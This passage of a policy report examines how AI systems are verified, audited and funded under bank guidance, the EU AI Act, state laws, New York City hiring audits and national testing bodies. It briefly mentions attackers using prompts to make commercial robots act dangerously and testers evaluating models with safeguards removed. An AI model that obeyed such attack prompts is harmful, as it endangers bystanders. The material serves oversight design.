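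On 17 April 2026, the agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the same three parts of validation. For a model that predicts loan defaults, these parts would work roughly as follows.

- **Conceptual soundness.** The validators ask whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense. A model trained only on years of low unemployment would raise a question.
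- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of 5,000 borrowers would default, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. A result of 130 is about three standard deviations too high if defaults are independent, so the model probably needs adjusting. In a recession defaults come together, and the evidence is weaker.
- **Monitoring.** They keep checking as customers, products and the economy change.

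The new guidance also keeps the idea of "effective challenge". The people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. OMB's rule for civilian agencies doesn't require reviewers to have that standing.

Banks are unusually well placed to check a lending model's predictions, because they see whether most borrowers repay. But they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, so they can't tell from their default figures if a model is wrongly rejecting a group of reliable borrowers.

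The replacement is weaker in several respects.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | No size threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC | Expected to be most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences of wrong or misused outputs | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review | Each model at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence | Some separation from developers and users | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
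| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Some of these changes are reasonable, since annual reviews of trivial models waste effort and a separate validation department can still do poor work. The change in the definition of risk deserves more attention, because a bank could rate a model that unfairly refuses mortgages as low-risk if the refusals may cost the bank very little. Lending laws still forbid discrimination, but the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

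The guidance is also not enforceable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law. They did so after JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades in 2012 while using a new risk model that understated the danger. The bank's own reviewers had approved the model, which used a spreadsheet that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank later paid about $920 million in penalties to US and British regulators, but stronger internal reviewers might have prevented part of the loss.

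The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks still have to manage the risks of these tools under the general rules. As a result, a bank has detailed principles for validating a statistical model of a kind it has used for decades, but almost nothing specific for an agent that answers customers or investigates suspicious payments. The agencies promised to ask for information about these tools "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

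A bank could voluntarily apply the old principles to an agent, and many probably will. Effective challenge and monitoring carry over easily. Outcomes analysis is harder because conversations have no equivalent of a loan default rate. The guidance expects banks to validate products they buy even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret, so banks have some experience with the limited access that buyers of language models get.

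### Hazards, incident data and the power to stop

The four sectors differ in whether the regulator has a defined hazard, finds out when it occurs, and can stop the system.

| | Defined hazard | Incident data | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Failures graded by severity | Mandatory reports and independent accident investigations | Ground the fleet or withdraw approval |
| Medical devices | Depends on each device's intended use | Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, which miss many wrong answers | Order a recall or withdraw authorisation |
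| Cars in the US | Crashes, but no federal test of automated driving | Crash reports from companies | Order a recall; states can suspend permits |
| Cars in Europe | Specific for some functions, such as cut-ins | Reports from manufacturers | Suspend or withdraw type approval |
| Banks in the US | Mainly financial loss to the bank | Defaults and losses, mostly inside the bank | Act against unsafe practices |

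Aviation regulators have the strongest position in every column and have approved the least machine learning. Excessive caution may be part of the reason, but another is that conventional software already flies aircraft very safely. An understaffed radiology department has more to gain from an imperfect machine learning program.

The other columns in the table depend most on incident data. The FDA can withdraw a device that has got worse, but only if someone notices. Suppose an update doubles the share of bleeds that the brain scan program misses, from 5% to 10%. A hospital that sees 40 bleeds a year would expect four misses instead of two, but even with the old version it would have had four or more in about one year out of seven. A hundred such hospitals together would expect 400 misses instead of 200, an increase far too large to be due to chance. To detect it, somebody has to record every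 bleed that the program missed and collect the figures in one place. A hospital that reports only deaths and obvious malfunctions will not produce those figures.

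## Should verification and validation be required by law, and by what means?

Aviation and medical device regulators can demand evidence because legislatures gave them that power. Most other uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, have no regulator that examines the system before people rely on it. The EU and several US states have started to pass laws, which differ in who has to check a system and what happens when it performs poorly.

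### The case for a legal duty

The argument for a mandate has three premises: AI failures harm people who took no part in buying the system, buyers can't judge the system's quality, and checks before use prevent harm that later remedies can't undo. All three hold for some uses of AI, but none holds for every use.

One argument for a legal requirement is that AI can harm people who had no say in its use. A claimant whose payment stops didn't choose the agency's fraud detector, and the pedestrian dragged by the Cruise car wasn't its customer. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, and recommends mandatory testing and certification. It warns that a robot that misunderstands its goal could injure passers-by, and that attackers can use prompts to make some commercial robots act dangerously. The argument is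 weaker for the many AI systems that mainly affect their buyers. If a shop's forecasting model orders too many umbrellas, the shop bears the loss, so it already has a reason to check the model.

Buyers can sometimes judge an AI system's quality if they make the effort. Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model with little outside evidence, but the Michigan researchers later measured its accuracy from ordinary patient records. Still, a supplier gains little from careful testing if most buyers can't tell its product from an untested one. Published test results would help buyers tell the difference, so their difficulty in judging quality supports a legal duty to test and publish more than a duty to obtain approval.

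Irreversible harm is a reason to require a check before a system is used. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, though perhaps not before the claimant loses her home, but nobody can compensate a person who has died. A check prevents such harm only if it finds the fault. Ordinary tests would reveal a sepsis model that misses two thirds of cases. They would probably have missed the Cruise car's response to a trapped pedestrian, and they can't demonstrate a very low death rate. For rare faults, monitoring and the power to stop a system matter more than a check beforehand.

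### The case against

One objection to a legal requirement is that the methods are immature. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC held a final vote on a draft specification for verification and validation analysis of AI, which closed in September 2025, then sent the draft back to the committee the next month (ISO/IEC, 2025). By design, the draft does not set a single approach for all AI systems. A law that required formal proof for every language model would require something NIST considers generally unachievable. But counting a model's errors on unseen cases is an established method, and a law can require it now.

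Legislators also change laws more slowly than developers change models. If a law named a benchmark, suppliers might soon train their models on its questions. The usual solution is to put the aim in the law and leave the details to standards bodies, but these bodies can be slow too.

Fixed costs burden small firms most. A €200,000 assessment would take 10% of a year's revenue from a firm that earns €2 million, and 0.01% from one that earns €2 billion. It makes more sense for legislators to scale the duty to the possible harm than to exempt small firms, because a small firm can still sell a dangerous product.

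A certificate can also make buyers careless. Suppose 100 products are dangerous and buyers' own checks catch half of them, which leaves 50 in use. If buyers stop checking because the law now requires a certificate, a certifier that catches 40 would leave 60 in use, 10 more than before the law.

A mandate can delay systems that save lives. A law that required statistical proof of a low death rate before release would have kept Waymo's cars off the road, despite their good record on serious injuries. Permits that allow a small fleet first and a larger one later would shorten the delay.

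These objections are persuasive against a single approval rule for all AI, but much weaker against a legal duty to measure errors in uses where failures seriously harm third parties.

### Five ways to require checks

| Instrument | Who checks | Against what | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or conformity assessment before sale | A regulator, an authorised outside body or the supplier itself | Legal requirements, often detailed in standards | No sale, withdrawal from the market, fines |
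| Recurring outside audits | An auditor, usually one the developer hires | The law or the developer's own published rules | Fines |
| Voluntary certification with legal benefits | A private body that the state has recognised | That body's methods, within limits the state sets | Loss of the benefit |
| Purchasing conditions | The buyer | The contract | Refusal to pay, termination |
| Liability and insurance | A court after the harm, an insurer before it | Reasonable care, or whether the product was defective | Damages, higher premiums or no cover |

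Purchasing conditions, which US federal agencies already use, bind only suppliers that want the contract. Liability also covers other companies, and it works even when nobody foresaw the failure. But an injured person has to discover that AI was involved and prove that it caused the harm, which a rejected job applicant can rarely do. Damages also deter a company only up to what it can pay, so a firm with $10 million in assets stands to lose the same amount whether it causes $10 million of damage or $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, though an insurer can't easily set a price for a new kind of system with no claims history.

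Liability can also reinforce a mandate. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, let courts presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. A supplier that skips a required test may therefore find it harder to defend itself.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes duties on suppliers of "high-risk" AI, which falls into two groups. The first is safety components and products that already need outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The second is listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Deciding who receives public benefits is a listed use, so an agency that stops payments when a fraud detector flags a case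 would probably be using high-risk AI.

Three articles contain most of the testing duties:

- Article 9 requires testing before sale or first use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.
- Article 10 requires data that represent the people and the setting in which the system will work.
- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the supplier must state the accuracy in the instructions.

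These duties cover both verification and validation. But the Act sets no accuracy thresholds, so the supplier of the fraud detector in the first section could choose 95% accuracy for each type of claim, achieve it and state it in the instructions, and most of the people the system flagged would still be honest. An authority could object that those thresholds didn't suit the purpose, but most likely only after the system was in use.

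The supplier can usually carry out the conformity assessment itself. In seven of the eight areas, it reviews its own quality system and technical documents and signs a declaration, with no outside check. For biometrics, it can do the same if it has fully applied official European standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised. High-risk products follow the procedure in their own sector's law.

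Even when a supplier assesses its own system, authorities can demand its documents, order the system off the market, and fine the supplier up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. A supplier can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it only does narrow or preparatory work. This resembles the "principal basis" argument in US agencies, except that the EU exemption is never available for a system that profiles people.

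A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the supplier planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. This exception works much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

Suppliers don't have to meet these duties yet because the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. A major reason was that the standards were late. A supplier that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the Act, but without the standards it has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means. Perlo and colleagues also complained in 2025 that the Act's overlap with the EU's machinery rules confuses robot makers. The delay supports the objection about immature standards, but it leaves job applicants and claimants without these protections for another 16 months.

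### California and Illinois

California's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI risks. Nobody has to use one under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

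An earlier version offered developers much more. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "powerful affirmative defense". Dropping the presumption was probably right, because a victim would have had to overcome a certificate from a body the developer chose and could pay. But developers now have little reason to volunteer for an audit that might produce evidence against them.

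The final law also omits the two levels of achievement proposed in an earlier version of the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described them as a minimum standard for meeting the law and an advanced standard for safety well beyond it. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the result a voluntary, flexible framework and says California is leading because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to.

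California's AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits from 2029. Auditors can't review their own work or use staff who, within the past year, worked for the client and were responsible for what is being audited. They also have to report what they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access.

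AB 1405 has some gaps. Auditors give their reports to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. The state collects information about auditors' methods and qualifications but doesn't examine their competence. An earlier version of the bill banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bans them from seeking one during the audit.

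Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire independent auditors every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits, starting in 2028, of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act is aimed at catastrophes, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It wouldn't help an agency find out whether a fraud detector works.

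The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework. The developer decides which results count as dangerous under that framework. If it chooses a lenient threshold and stays within it, the auditor can find full compliance. The auditor may see all material reasonably needed, including unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish the audit report and send it to state officials, but it can redact trade secrets and security information from both copies.

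Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can pursue them. A $3 million penalty is only 0.6% of the minimum revenue for a company to be covered by the law.

### The White House accord and federal pre-emption

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on checking advanced models. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to four layers of checks:

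1. internal controls on its models during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to set standards themselves. The accord could bring in outside auditors sooner than Illinois will. But the public can't tell whether a company has kept its promise unless somebody publishes what the auditors examined and found. According to the accord itself, it "may make sense"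 to turn the steps into law.

Congress could pre-empt, or override, state laws on AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a federal bill to pre-empt many of them, though not rules on what states themselves buy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law that displaces the California or Illinois statutes.

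The usual argument for pre-emption is that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois, California and New York use the same core template for the largest developers. The patchwork argument is therefore weak for these three laws, although it may be stronger for state rules on hiring or insurance. Illinois has also prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply through federal requirements that the state has recognised, as long as those include equivalent audits.

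### New York City's hiring audits

The most useful evidence on how an audit law works in practice comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

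For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so 4.6% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Compliance could have been anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 did. Outsiders can't tell where in that range it fell, and the investigators may also have missed reports that were hard to find.

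A later audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that the city wasn't finding many violations either. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Although these cases were unproven, the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements.

The audit is also narrow. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the auditor reports a ratio of 0.6. The employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although discrimination law still applies. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the people selected are good at the job, so a tool that picked applicants at random could get an excellent result.

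Local Law 144's problems show that a law does little if companies decide privately whether it applies to them, not that audits are useless. If every employer had to declare all its tools in a public register, including those it considers exempt, officials could at least check the exemptions.

### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they have a duty to the regulator. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, it had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing.

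Boeing's engineers underrated the danger of MCAS, the program involved in both crashes. Delegation made the mistake harder to catch. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this but didn't tell the agency. Boeing later gave MCAS more power over the aircraft's tail, and its technical pilots hid the change from the FAA staff who decided what training crews would need. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees acting for the FAA reported undue pressure.

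Commercial aviation achieved its very low death rate while relying heavily on delegation to manufacturers, whose engineers often know a design better than any regulator can. The FAA's own staff might also have missed the fault in Boeing's MCAS, but they had less chance of finding it because they lacked information that Boeing had. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees act on its behalf, prohibited managers from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

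An EU supplier that assesses its own hiring software has even less supervision than Boeing had, because no regulator sees the evidence before the software is sold. Hiring software can usually do less harm than an aircraft, which justifies some of the difference.

### Conflicts of interest, access and pass marks

Illinois and California both forbid auditors' fees that depend on the result, but auditors still have an incentive to please the client. For example, an auditor who earns $1 million a year and hopes to keep the work for five years risks $4 million of later income by writing a harsh first report.

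An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked can help. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants then polluted less. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a language model, but the incentives aren't specific to pollution.

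Access affects how much an audit can find. An auditor who sees only the documents that a developer selects is in much the same position as the FAA staff who didn't know how MCAS had changed. California's requirement to report gaps in access is an easy way to reveal when an auditor's access was limited, and Illinois could usefully copy it.

Even an honest auditor with full access can't fail a system if there is no pass mark. The EU leaves it to the supplier to set one, Illinois lets the developer define its own thresholds, and New York City has none. By contrast, the Gujarat auditors could report a violation because the state had set a pollution limit.

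The first section suggested that at most half of the people the fraud detector flags should be innocent, and that limit could serve as a pass mark. Testers could measure the innocent share in 1,000 recent flags from the agency that will use the program. If 470 of those flagged turned out to be innocent, testers could be 95% confident that the true share was below half. As with the FDA's change plans, the rule should also limit the number of attempts.

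Someone other than the supplier should decide how much error is acceptable, since the people affected by errors have no say in the supplier's decision. Legislators or regulators can set limits for narrow tasks, as the UN did for automated cars responding to vehicles that cut in on a motorway. Nobody can yet set limits for every harm that a general-purpose chatbot might cause. A law on chatbots could instead require independent testers to publish their methods and results, so that each buyer can set a limit for its own use.

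## Who would do the testing, and who would pay?

A legal duty to test achieves little unless competent testers exist and somebody pays them without controlling what they report. Funding can support research on testing methods, shared facilities and test data, or assessments of particular products. Governments already fund some research and a few shared facilities, but outside regulated sectors they mostly leave product assessment to suppliers.

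### Public testing bodies

The main US tester of advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took on its current role in 2025. Its name changed again in 2026, and it now appears in official documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It focuses on national security risks, such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

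CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, and it can't demand a model or delay its release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for an attacker who got past them. Agencies that buy AI rarely get this much access.

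CAISI's independence is also fragile. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two unnamed former officials also told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) had already mentioned reports of an order to stop publishing. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons could help an attacker, but hospitals and benefits agencies can't learn from results they don't see.

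The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year in all, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30. Like CAISI, the British institute relies on voluntary access to models, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require access to general-purpose models for evaluation and to fine providers that refuse.

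NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) is a shared facility that tests models on hidden data. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that the programme started with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participation is voluntary, and NIST plans to publish the results. Benefits agencies could contribute past claims if they removed personal details, but they would still have to test the rest of each supplier's system themselves.

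The EU's testing and experimentation facilities let companies try whole products in realistic settings. A company might run a weeding robot in a field or a diagnostic tool in a hospital. Four networks, for farming, health, manufacturing and cities, started in 2023 with more than €220 million in funding over five years from the EU, national governments and other partners. The facilities can help developers find faults, but they have no power to keep a product off the market.

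### Private assessors

Accounting firms audit companies' procedures, certification companies such as TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions test products, and non-profits such as METR evaluate the abilities of advanced models.

Accreditation, an outside check that an assessor is competent, covers only parts of this work. A laboratory can get accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 for specific tests. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that certify a company's procedures for managing AI (its AI management system). A company could hold such a certificate and still sell a fraud detector whose flags are wrong 84% of the time. For AI agents, an accreditor would have little to check an assessor against. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

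Assessors also depend on the companies they test. Large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A non-profit can refuse a developer's money, but it still needs access to the developer's next model, so it has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer.

Demand for assessors will probably grow faster than supply. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies behind the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. If a few very rich companies hire most of the experienced people, a local benefits office may struggle to find good assessors.

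### Which research matters most for approval?

The National Academies list ten gaps in research on machine learning for safety-critical systems. Several concern how developers build a model: specifying and collecting data, coping with distribution shift, preventing shortcuts, explaining outputs, and representing uncertainty. Closing any of these gaps could make systems safer, but whoever approves a system needs ways to judge the finished product.

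The most important gap for approval is the lack of application-centred evaluation, which examines the whole system in the setting where it will work. The National Academies found little research or established practice on evaluating learned components during integration or after deployment. Researchers have mostly studied reliability under expected conditions. They have done less on robustness to somewhat unusual conditions, and very little on resilience, the ability to cope with or recover from something unforeseen. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian lacked resilience, which an accuracy score for its vision model would not have measured.

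The next need is better metrics, because an approver has to relate a model's errors to the harm they could cause, and an average error rate can hide the most dangerous cases. The committee wants public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe a failure would be in each. Developers could then try to keep the risk tolerable across different mixes of scenarios. Many companies and regulators could use the same dataset, so it is a good candidate for public funding.

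Formal verification research matters less for most near-term approvals. The National Academies judge current methods to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models.

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) proposes that the US coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, plus $80–100 million for a research institute. The $1.5 billion alone comes to $300 million a year, 30 times CAISI's appropriation. As in DARPA's CLARA programme, the rules would still depend on the learned component's output. Evaluation research looks like a safer first investment because it would be useful whichever kind of AI succeeds.

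### The AI Action Plan and its funding

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate AI for their own missions, more research on measurement, and secure testbeds where researchers could try systems in realistic settings. It also recommended that CAISI test advanced models for national security risks and that DARPA lead research on interpretability, control and robustness.

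These recommendations came without a budget. Some of the work has gone ahead, including NIST's draft guidance, AITE and DARPA's AI Forge. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST also presented its practices for incidents during training and evaluation as progress on the plan. CAISI's funding has grown more slowly than its list of tasks.

| Yearly amount for CAISI | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
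| $20 million | Authorisation for fiscal 2027 to 2032 in a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the plan's tasks |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all of the plan's tasks |
| $100 million | House Republicans' proposal for 2027 to 2029 |

Only the first row is money that Congress has provided. An authorisation lets Congress fund something later but doesn't provide the money. IFP puts CAISI's actual resources for 2026 at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and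 acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right amount. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that by November a broader Republican bill contained the $100 million figure, and that its supporters hoped to pass it before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027.

The administration's request would also shift money within NIST. The slides in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) show CAISI gaining $17 million while funding for laboratory programmes falls from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST says it would protect its AI work. But CAISI's extra money would mainly fund testing commercial models for security threats and tracking Chinese models, so little of it would help an agency check a system such as a fraud detector.

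### An illustration: assessing federal high-impact AI every year

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and labelled 12% of them high-impact, or about 430. IFP's figures give a rough cost for assessing them. Start with $350,000 for a technical employee and add one support worker for every eight technical staff, which is within IFP's range. Then add IFP's 10% for other overheads, followed by 18% for contractors and computing:

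$350,000 × 1.125 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $511,000 per technical staff-year.

The staff times below are assumptions made for this illustration.

| | Basic check | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Review the documents and rerun the agency's tests on new cases | Build a hidden test set from the agency's cases, try to provoke failures, and run a trial with users |
| Technical staff time per system | 1 month | 12 months, such as three people for four months |
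| Cost per system | $43,000 | $511,000 |
| Technical staff for 430 systems | 36 | 430 |
| Total per year | $18 million | $220 million |

These totals leave out the agencies' own time, which could be substantial. If a caseworker needs an hour to establish the right answer to each of 1,000 past claims, one test set takes more than half a working year. Agents would cost more to test than simple classifiers, because testers have to read the steps an agent took as well as its final answer.

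Even the basic check would cost more than CAISI's appropriation. Fully assessing everything would require roughly four times the British institute's technical staff, and the government probably couldn't hire that many qualified people. A more realistic plan is a full assessment for the riskiest tenth and a basic check for the rest, which would cost about $38 million a year.

The cost of testing depends on which uses agencies count as high-impact. In 2025, they exempted 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Giving those a basic check would add less than $5 million, so cost is a weak reason for leaving them out.

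### Who gains influence under each funding model?

| Model | Example | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 | Congress and the administration |
| Fixed user fees | FDA in fiscal 2026: $26,067 for a standard 510(k) submission, $579,272 for premarket approval | Manufacturers, which negotiate fees and review targets with the FDA |
| Hourly charges | US nuclear licensing: about $320 per hour of staff time | Applicants that can afford a long review |
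| Levies | EU fee on very large online platforms: at most 0.05% of worldwide net income | The regulator, though the largest payers will want a say in its budget |
| Philanthropy | NSF's $20 million safety research programme, with two philanthropic funders | Donors, who choose the topics |

Appropriations suit research and shared test data because many organisations can use the results and no single supplier has much reason to pay for them. Funding the work this way risks political control, which Congress could reduce by requiring CAISI to publish its findings, with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker.

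A levy would give the tester a steadier income, because the money wouldn't depend on an annual vote. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay $14 million a year. The EU's formula would suit AI poorly, because a company that makes no profit pays nothing, however risky its products are.

Philanthropies can pay for work that politicians or companies would rather avoid, but donors can stop giving, and those who worry mainly about catastrophes may never fund tests of a fraud detector. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, which would let companies and philanthropies pay for fellowships and partnerships, but it expects appropriations to keep funding CAISI's core work. Without that division, the companies CAISI tests could end up paying its testers.

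User fees suit the assessment of particular products. The FDA's fees are close to the illustration's costs of $43,000 and $511,000 per system, although FDA staff mostly review a manufacturer's evidence instead of running tests. Taxpayers also pay part of the FDA's costs, and small firms are charged much less, $6,517 for a 510(k). Hourly charges match the actual work more closely, but they make a slow review expensive. Congress has cut the hourly rate for nuclear reviews by more than half for developers of advanced reactors.

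Fees can still distort decisions. The FDA's drug fees come with deadlines for its reviews, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. But a manufacturer that dislikes the FDA's decision can't turn to another US regulator, whereas a developer can replace its auditor.

The safest arrangement for privately sold AI is therefore similar to the one in the Gujarat experiment. Suppliers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the assessor, pay it and recheck some of its work. When a public agency buys the AI, it may as well pay for the assessment directly, because the supplier would probably add the fee to its price. The agency would then choose the assessor and own the results, which it could share with the next agency considering the same product.
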